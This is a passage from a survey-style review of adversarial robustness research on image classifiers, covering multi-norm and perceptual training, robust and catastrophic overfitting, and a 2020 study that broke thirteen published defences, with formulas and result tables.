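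Results on photographs may differ from results on this task, and Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict on CIFAR-10. They trained separate networks against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and L1 perturbations of up to about 7.8. The networks reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, respectively, against the type of attack they were trained on. Without any conflict, a single network could have reached up to 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. Their best network reached 61.1% against such an attacker.

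### Transfer between attack types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared more kinds of attack on larger images. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against L∞, L2 and L1 changes, smooth "elastic" warping of the image, and changes to its JPEG-compressed form. They tested every network against 32 attacks of these five types, at many sizes.

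Training on strong elastic warping improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against all the other types. L2 training did slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but better against everything else. The range of attack sizes mattered too, because an L2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed on large ones.

A few months later, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test suite called ImageNet-UA from six attacks that designers should not use in training. Three of them optimize artificial fog, snowflakes and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The other three are L1, elastic and JPEG attacks. The score for an attack $A$ is

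$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the model under } A \text{ at size } \epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training directly against } A \text{ at size } \epsilon_k} .$$

A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one trained for that attack. The table gives some of the results, with the L2 budget measured on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ attacks | Mean score on the six other attacks |
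|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training does help against unfamiliar attacks, since even the weakest result here is more than twice that of ordinary training. However, raising the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score but lowered the mean score on the other attacks. An evaluator who ran only L∞ attacks would have called the network trained at 16/255 more robust. The scores may overstate every network's robustness, because each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any error.

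Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and uses no attack, raised the score of an ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Its score is well below those from adversarial training, but it takes far less computation.

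### Training against several norms

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change used in training and others, so the worst-case loss under this attacker is at least as high as under the training attack. Researchers who train against several norms measure something similar called union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm.

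Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training methods that run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" method trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the "average" method trains on all of them. With three norms, each method takes about three times as long as PGD training in one norm. Tramèr and Boneh also needed a better L1 attack, because the steepest step in the L1 norm changes only the value with the largest gradient. Their attack changes all values whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile.

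On CIFAR-10, the max method reached 61.1% union accuracy and the average method 59.4%, compared with 16.4% for L∞ training alone. On MNIST, training against all three norms gave only about 50%, although separate networks did well in each norm. The conflict between the norms and gradient masking both contributed. Like Mądry's network, the network trained on all three norms learned to cut off pixel values below a threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so a gradient attack doesn't find this change. PGD training can therefore mask gradients in norms other than L∞, even when it includes attacks in those norms.

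*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* replaces the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient once at the current altered image.
2. It takes one candidate step for each norm and returns each candidate to that norm's budget.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there.

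The attack can switch norms along the way and find changes that three separate attacks would miss. Training with it raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.6% to 47.0%, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. On MNIST, it raised union accuracy from 42.1% to 58.4%. This training takes about twice as long as training in one norm.

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) argued that training against L1 and L∞ attacks is enough to resist L2 attacks too. If a linear classifier resists two changes to an input, it also resists any weighted average of them, because the resulting shift in the score is the same weighted average of the two separate shifts and so never exceeds the larger one. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L1 and L∞ sets alone contain every L2 change up to a length of about 0.22. When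 all the weighted averages are included, Croce and Hein's formula gives a length of about 0.61, which is more than the L2 budget of 0.5. The argument is exact for linear classifiers, and they conjectured that it holds approximately for networks.

Their method, E-AT, switches between L1 and L∞ attacks from batch to batch. They found that a network already robust in one norm needs only brief further training to become robust in the others. The table shows an L∞-trained network before and after three more passes over CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

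| Further training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Average | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

E-AT lowered L∞ accuracy by about four points and clean accuracy by one point, but raised union accuracy by more than 34 points. It did as well against L2 attacks as the methods that train on them, which supports the conjecture. The best three methods differ by less than repeated runs of the same method do, so the advantage of multi steepest descent is much less clear here than in its original tests. With a much larger network, E-AT reached more than 51% union accuracy, and one pass over ImageNet produced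 the first ImageNet network robust in several norms.

Union accuracy does not account for attackers who combine two kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh tested such attacks by allowing each kind part of its usual budget. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%, consistent with the argument about weighted averages. That argument does not apply to mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, which reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

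### Perceptual distances

Adding norms one at a time cannot cover every change that a person would overlook. A rotation by a few degrees is hardly noticeable but changes many pixels by large amounts. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) therefore proposes a budget based on how different two images look. It uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a trained network. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scaled activations for image $x$, the attacker must keep

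$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

A single budget on LPIPS distance can cover small pixel changes, recolouring and slight warping, so a designer need not list attack types in advance. The method depends on how well LPIPS matches human vision, and the network that computes it may misjudge some changes. Training is also harder than with an L∞ budget. Clipping immediately brings an image back within an L∞ budget, but there is no equally simple operation for a distance that a network computes.

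*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) introduces an approximation of LPIPS training that needs less computation. The approximation did better than training with pixel norms, but it was tested on common image corruptions, not adversarial attacks.

### Corruptions and shifted test data

Common corruptions are image changes, such as blur, noise, fog and low contrast, that are not designed to fool the network. Early studies disagreed on whether adversarial training helps against them. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ training can make ImageNet networks much worse on corrupted images, especially with fog and low contrast, and that MNIST networks also did worse. Two earlier studies had found improvements on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

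The size of the budget probably explains part of the disagreement. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* found that adversarial training in a pixel norm improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images if the budget is well chosen. The training also made the networks' stated confidence match their accuracy better, and it worked better than adding random noise to the training images, because a network trained on noise of one strength adapts to that strength. Its gains added to those from AugMix and similar methods. The best budget for corruptions need not give the highest robust accuracy, just as the best L∞ score in Kang's tests did not go with the best score on unfamiliar attacks.

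Fog remained a problem in those tests too, although L2 training substantially improved the score against every other ImageNet-UA attack. This may be because fog lowers contrast over large areas, a change that small pixel budgets hardly cover.

Performance on artificial corruptions may not predict performance well on test images that differ for natural reasons, such as photographs from another source. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work which found that robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural shifts in networks trained from scratch. Moving a robust network to a new dataset or task is a separate problem, because the network then has to learn new labels.

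### Results from 2025 and 2026

Testing in a single norm still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench in several norms. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than their L∞ accuracy on average over the norms, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, as such models had been in 2017.

Training methods have improved union accuracy by a few points at a time. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks taken from a curve of parameter settings, and a router chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100 it reached a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent and 15.9% for the best rival method. On 100 ImageNet classes it reached 39.7%, compared with 35.8% and 37.5%, and its clean accuracy was 73.6%. So even on the easier dataset, an attacker who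 can choose among three norms still succeeds on most images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also describes gains against diverse attacks as limited, and adds that larger models and ensembles require too much computation to be practical.

Results on CIFAR-10 are hard to compare because papers use different budgets. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing multi-norm method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy both with budgets of 2/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 and with budgets of 8/255 and 1.5. Neither pair matches the 8/255 and 0.5 that Croce and Hein used.

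The meaning of "union" also varies. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, which is never lower than the true union accuracy and can be much higher.

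## 2020: Robust overfitting, and the collapse of single-step training

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test images with longer training, or at least get no worse, even after they have learned every training image. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy on test images falls while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

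### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, or passes over the training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% under a 10-step PGD attack, but by the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%.

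The same thing happened on every dataset tested. In the table, "best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on test images, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, L2 0.5 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
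| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 0.5 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet results are more extreme but less informative. Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks, whose accuracy then fluctuated widely, and clean accuracy collapsed as well. The paper also gives three different values for the L2 budget on ImageNet.

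Robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before any drop. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues tried four schedules that changed the rate more gradually. All four produced smoother curves with lower peaks, but robust overfitting still occurred.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network regularly during training and keeping the most robust copy. Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer training methods. TRADES, which lets a designer set the balance between clean and robust accuracy, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the published figures for PGD training. But its public code stopped training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, close to the peak in robust accuracy.

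When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%. PGD training on the same network design reached 57.7% under the same attack when stopped at its own peak. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the peaks were 55.0% for TRADES and 56.8% for PGD training. The apparent advantage of TRADES had therefore come mostly from stopping at a better time.

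Choosing the copy with the best accuracy on the test images inflates the result, because the test set has influenced the choice. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by holding out 1,000 training images and using those to choose instead. An 18-layer network chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the copy that did best on the test set. Early stopping was still common in 2026, when Wang and colleagues used it to compare TRADES with PGD training.

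### Remedies that did not beat it

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, tuning each one on CIFAR-10.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
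| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with predicted labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The two penalties discourage large weights. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. None of these methods prevented the decline at weak settings, and at strong settings they kept the network from learning enough.

The last method added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Its accuracy varied by several points from epoch to epoch near the end of training, which explains most of the gap between its best and final results. It was the only method that clearly did better when combined with early stopping than early stopping did alone.

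### Why larger networks did not help

In ordinary training, test error often rises as networks approach the size at which they can just fit the training data, then falls as they grow further. Researchers call this double descent, which they use to explain why very large networks overfit so little. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the width of a 28-layer network, but every width still showed robust overfitting. The widest network they could train peaked at 58.2% robust accuracy and ended at 51.2%.

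More width and more training both help a network fit its training set, but they affect robustness differently. A wider network reaches a better solution by the middle of training, so its robust accuracy peaks higher. It also has enough capacity to keep fitting the altered training images after the peak, and its robust accuracy falls as training continues. At every width, the checkpoint that was most robust on test images fitted the altered training images less closely than the final network did. Double descent compares networks of different sizes, so it does not predict how one network changes as it trains longer.

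### Memorized labels and ambiguous images

Rice and colleagues left the cause open. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributed it to the training labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. If a photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, the worst change within the budget may make it so ambiguous that a good classifier should give neither class a high probability, but the label still gives "cat" a probability of 1. On this account, the network learns the easier images first and later memorizes the hard ones with their overconfident labels, which makes it less robust on new images.

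They found that robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where an attack makes few images ambiguous. They also found that two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses under attack. This suggests that the hardness belongs to the images themselves. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that the hard images cause the decline.

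Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested this more directly by removing hard images. They scored each training image by how often the network classified it correctly under attack during training:

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of epochs in which the altered image gets the correct label}}{\text{total number of epochs}} .$$

An image that the network classified correctly in 150 of 200 epochs has a score of 0.75. The images with the lowest scores often look ambiguous to people too. Removing about 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, starting with the lowest scores, eliminated robust overfitting in PGD training. TRADES required removing about 50%. Removing the same number of images at random did not help. Most of the low-scoring images were also unnecessary, since removing up to 40% of the training set in this order lowered PGD training's best robust accuracy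 by less than one percentage point.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They removed training images according to the network's current loss on them under attack. Robust overfitting still occurred when they removed large-loss images at about epoch 100, but not when they removed small-loss images. They concluded that the overfitting comes from images the network already classifies well despite the attack.

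The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images whose loss was larger before the learning rate fell and small afterwards. These may include many of the images that the memorization account describes, at a later stage of training. Leaving out small-loss images also stops the network from becoming very confident about any altered image, which should prevent memorization. It is harder to explain why removing large-loss images didn't help, but ranking images by their loss at one moment is different from ranking them by a score over the whole of training. Nobody in this exchange ran both removal procedures on the same network, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

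Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the small-loss images but raising their loss. One version scales any loss below 1.5 up to 1.5, the loss at which the correct class has a probability of about 22%. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to rise from 52.3% to 56.9%, and the decline disappeared. Under AutoAttack, it was only 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary PGD training. They expected a weakness of this kind and meant this version only as a test of the cause. But the missing decline is weak evidence, because the network had little robustness to lose at any point in training. Their second version, which changes the network's weights instead, is better evidence. It reached 50.7% under AutoAttack and still had 50.3% at the end of training.

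### Sharp minima

Other researchers looked at the parameters instead of the images. Training searches for parameters with a low loss, and the minimum it finds may be flat or sharp. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Since the best parameters for new images differ slightly from the best for training images, parameters at a flat minimum should work better on new images than those at a sharp one.

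*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that the loss landscape was flat until epoch 103 of 200, when the network was most robust, and became steadily sharper after that. The final network had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this instead of judging it from plots. They defined sharpness as the average rise in the worst-case loss when the parameters $\theta$ change by a random amount $\nu$:

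$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The random change in each layer can be up to half as large as the layer's weights. A fixed limit would be misleading, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave the network's outputs unchanged. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled a network without affecting its robustness, one common measure of sharpness went from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling.

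Across all the networks they trained, sharpness under random changes to the parameters had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack on test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for sharpness under the worst change. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four proposed measures of complexity on networks trained with true or random labels, and found that flatness in the parameters was the most reliable indicator of the gap between training and test robustness.

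Sharpness's correlation with loss can exaggerate its connection with accuracy. Under attack, overfitted CIFAR-10 networks often have a loss above 2.3, the loss of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. Reducing a loss this high mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. In Stutz's tests, label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, almost halved sharpness but raised final robust accuracy only from 37.2% to 38.8%. The flattest network in the main comparison reached 41.4%, well below the most robust ones. Sharpness is a good sign that a network is overfitting, but it doesn't explain why training moves towards sharp minima.

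### The balance between training and attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains the timing of the decline. It treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer, who adjusts the parameters, and an attacker, who alters the images. At a high learning rate, the two are in balance and robust accuracy stays roughly level. Lowering the rate lets the trainer fit the current altered images much more closely, including their non-robust features, which are patterns that predict a class but can be reversed by a small change.

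An altered dog image, for instance, may contain faint patterns typical of cats but still be labeled "dog". A network that memorizes this image can learn to associate those cat patterns with dogs, which causes errors on new images. Three methods of restoring the balance by changing what the trainer or the attacker can do reduced robust overfitting considerably.

In this account, as in the memorization account, the network learns something false late in training, but it learns it from features that the attack adds instead of from ambiguous images. This explanation fits the jump and decline on CIFAR-10 well. On SVHN, the decline came before any drop in the learning rate, which suggests that a low rate matters more than the drop itself.

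Robey and colleagues questioned the game itself in 2023. Mądry's formulation is zero-sum, because the attacker maximizes the same cross-entropy loss that the trainer minimizes. The trainer has a good reason to use it, since low cross-entropy guarantees few errors. For the attacker, high cross-entropy does not guarantee an error. Suppose that there are ten classes and two possible changes to an image:

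- After the first, the correct class has a probability of 28% and each of the others has 8%. The loss is 1.27 and the answer is still right.
- After the second, the correct class has 45% and one wrong class has 55%. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first change and fails. Robey and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a separate objective, which makes the game non-zero-sum. If $f_j$ is the score of class $j$, the attacker looks for

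$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \max_{j\ne y}\big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big),$$

and the trainer minimizes cross-entropy at $x+\delta^*$. They reported robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without robust overfitting. This is evidence that the attacker's loss plays a part. It does not rule out the other explanations, since a different attack also changes which images the network finds hard and how confident it becomes.

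### What the theory explains

Li and Li (2025) asked why a network would end up accurate on clean images but robust only on its training images. They studied two classes of well-separated points and assumed that a reasonably small network can classify unaltered inputs. Such a network needs only about $nd$ extra parameters, for $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, to classify every point in a small region around each training example correctly. A network that is robust on all inputs may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $d$, so memorizing the regions around the training examples can be a far simpler way to get a low training loss. They also proved that training a two-layer network on one artificial task leads to this kind of memorization. The exponential figure is a worst case, and photographs may require far fewer parameters.

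Other theoretical work studies when overfitting is harmless. In benign overfitting, a model fits every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still predicts almost as well as possible on new data. Chen, Cao and Gu proved in 2021 that this can also happen in adversarial training. Their theorem covers linear classifiers trained on two noisy clusters of points, with moderate attack budgets and many more dimensions than training examples. The extra dimensions let the classifier fit each wrong label using directions that hardly affect its other predictions.

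CIFAR-10 does not meet these conditions. It has more training images (50,000) than dimensions (3,072), and deep networks are not linear. Even where the conditions on dimension hold, overfitting that is harmless on clean inputs may be harmful under attack. Hao and Zhang proved this in 2024 for linear regression without adversarial training. Fitting the noise adds many tiny errors to the model's weights, which an attacker can exploit as in Schmidt's Gaussian task. The theorems and the experiments are compatible because they describe different situations.

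### Remedies after 2020

Stutz and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network with many of the proposed remedies and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the robust accuracy for some of these remedies.

| Method | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
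| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Weight averaging | 90.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 67.2% | 41.9% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The methods that prevented most of the decline also made the network fit its training images less closely. With early stopping, all the methods that used no extra data were within about two points of one another. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

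AutoAugment applies varied combinations of edits, such as rotations and colour changes, to the training images. The network rarely sees the same version of an image twice, which makes memorizing harder. AutoAugment did much better here than cutout and mixup had in Rice's experiments, so data augmentation can stop robust overfitting if it is varied enough.

Weight averaging keeps a second set of parameters, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after each training step:

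$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta .$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, this is an average over roughly the last thousand steps. Each batch moves the current parameters in a different direction, while the average stays nearer the middle of the low-loss region, where the loss tends to be flatter. Averaging raised the peak in Stutz's tests but did little to stop the decline, presumably because the networks being averaged eventually overfit too.

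Adversarial weight perturbation looks for flat minima directly. The attacker may change the parameters as well as the images, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\| \text{ in every layer } l .$$

For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It alters the images with ten steps of PGD.
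2. It takes one step in the parameters in the direction that raises the average loss on these altered images, with a length of, for example, 0.5% of each layer's weights.
3. It computes the gradient at the changed parameters.
4. It removes the change and uses that gradient to update the original parameters.

The third step penalizes sharp minima, where a small change to the parameters makes the loss high. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, this added about 8% to training time and raised the best robust accuracy of an 18-layer network under PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. On a larger network under AutoAttack, it raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% for PGD training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. Random changes to the parameters had almost no effect until they were about a hundred times larger than the adversarial ones, and by then they interfered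 with training. The method also depends on its settings, and Stutz and colleagues still saw robust overfitting when the adversarial changes were too small.

Softened labels address the overconfidence that Dong, Xu and colleagues blamed. Their method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each training image. After each epoch, it combines 90% of the old average with 10% of the new prediction, and adds a penalty to the loss:

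$$L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta)-p_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta$ gives the network's class probabilities and the weight $w$ rises to 30. Suppose there are two classes and the network has so far given an image's correct class a probability of 60% on average. Raising this to 90% on the altered image would reduce the cross-entropy loss by about 0.4 but add a penalty of 5.4. The network therefore stays unsure about hard images, while easy images, which it has predicted confidently from early on, are hardly affected.

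Temporal ensembling raised an 18-layer network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the final one, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 1.4 points at the best checkpoint. An earlier method, which combined weight averaging with labels softened by other networks' predictions, reached 50.4% and 49.8% and raised clean accuracy by about a point, so it arguably balances robust and clean accuracy better.

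*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that training with softened labels also produces a flatter loss around the parameters than PGD training does. Explanations based on memorized labels and on sharp minima may therefore describe much the same process. Larger gains came from more training data, including images made by generative models.

### Free and fast training

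While some researchers tried to stop robust overfitting, others tried to reduce the sevenfold increase in computation that PGD training requires, and ran into a different kind of collapse. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can compute gradients for both the parameters and the image, but PGD training uses only the image gradient during the attack. Free training uses both gradients to update the network and the altered images together. It repeats each batch several times and reduces the number of epochs to match.

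In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM with a method called fast adversarial training. They started each attack at a random point within the budget, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the total perturbation to 8/255. With a short schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. Free training took about ten hours to reach the same level. The result was surprising because Mądry's FGSM-trained network had been 0% accurate under PGD.

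### Catastrophic overfitting

During fast training, a network could become steadily more robust for many epochs and then, often within a single epoch, lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They checked for it during training by running PGD on a batch of training images, and stopped when accuracy under the attack fell sharply.

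Catastrophic overfitting is a separate problem from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. Rice and colleagues explain that in catastrophic overfitting the network has adapted to a weak attack, so a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network remains robust on its training images but loses robustness on new ones, even under the attack used in training.

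Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues ran fast training for 200 epochs, the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented that, but robust accuracy still declined gradually, from 46.3% to 40.2%. Training for only 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, avoided both problems and ended at 46.8%.

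### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) traced the collapse to the failure of FGSM's assumption that the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Suppose the loss along the attack's direction changes by $5\sin(\pi\delta/8)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the perturbation in units of 1/255 and the budget is 8. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM moves the full 8 units, where the sine is zero again. The loss there is the same as at the original image, so the network looks perfectly robust to FGSM. PGD with a step size of 2 units reaches the peak at $\delta=4$ after two steps, where the loss is 5 higher.

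This is the same failure that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, but here it appears suddenly in a network that had been robust. Once the loss starts to curve in this way, FGSM returns harmless images and training no longer corrects the curvature, which probably explains why the collapse is so fast. The failure does not require a deep network, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in one with a single convolutional layer and a few filters.

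They measured local linearity by comparing the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $\eta$ within the budget. If the loss is linear, the two gradients point in the same direction and their cosine is 1. When catastrophic overfitting began, the cosine fell sharply. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for gradients that disagree:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

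GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets where fast training failed. However, its penalty contains gradients, so training on it requires another round of differentiation, which uses up much of the time that a single-step attack saves.

### How random noise helps

Fast training differs from plain FGSM mainly in its random start, which seemed to be why it worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps mostly by making the attack smaller. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 8 levels. With a random start and a step of 10 levels, a change that starts at −6 ends at only +4, while one that starts at +3 is clipped to +8. The average change is about 6.9 levels, and a loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. On this view the random start only delays the collapse, and they showed that it returns at larger perturbation budgets.

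In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes an FGSM step from there and does not clip the result. It avoided catastrophic overfitting at budgets where the original random start failed. A smaller attack cannot explain this, because the changes are larger on average than those of plain FGSM. Strong noise may instead make it harder for the network to distort its loss around the few points where a predictable attack would land. N-FGSM also matched or exceeded the robustness of GradAlign in about a third of the time.

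## 2020: Thirteen more broken defences and a standard attack

A weak attack can make the less robust of two training methods look more robust, as 20-step PGD did when Yu and colleagues scaled up small losses. Early in 2020, two papers published within weeks of each other proposed ways to prevent such mistakes. One argued that researchers must design an attack by hand for every defence, while the other offered a fixed set of attacks to run on all of them.

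### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, looking for a variety of ideas. Most papers included an adaptive attack, but three had none. All thirteen defences failed against better attacks, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

The table shows six of the defences, tested on CIFAR-10 under L∞ budgets. A budget of 0.031 is almost the same as 8/255.

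| Defence | Idea | Budget | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many two-class networks | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ in their predictions | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
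| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one robust detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

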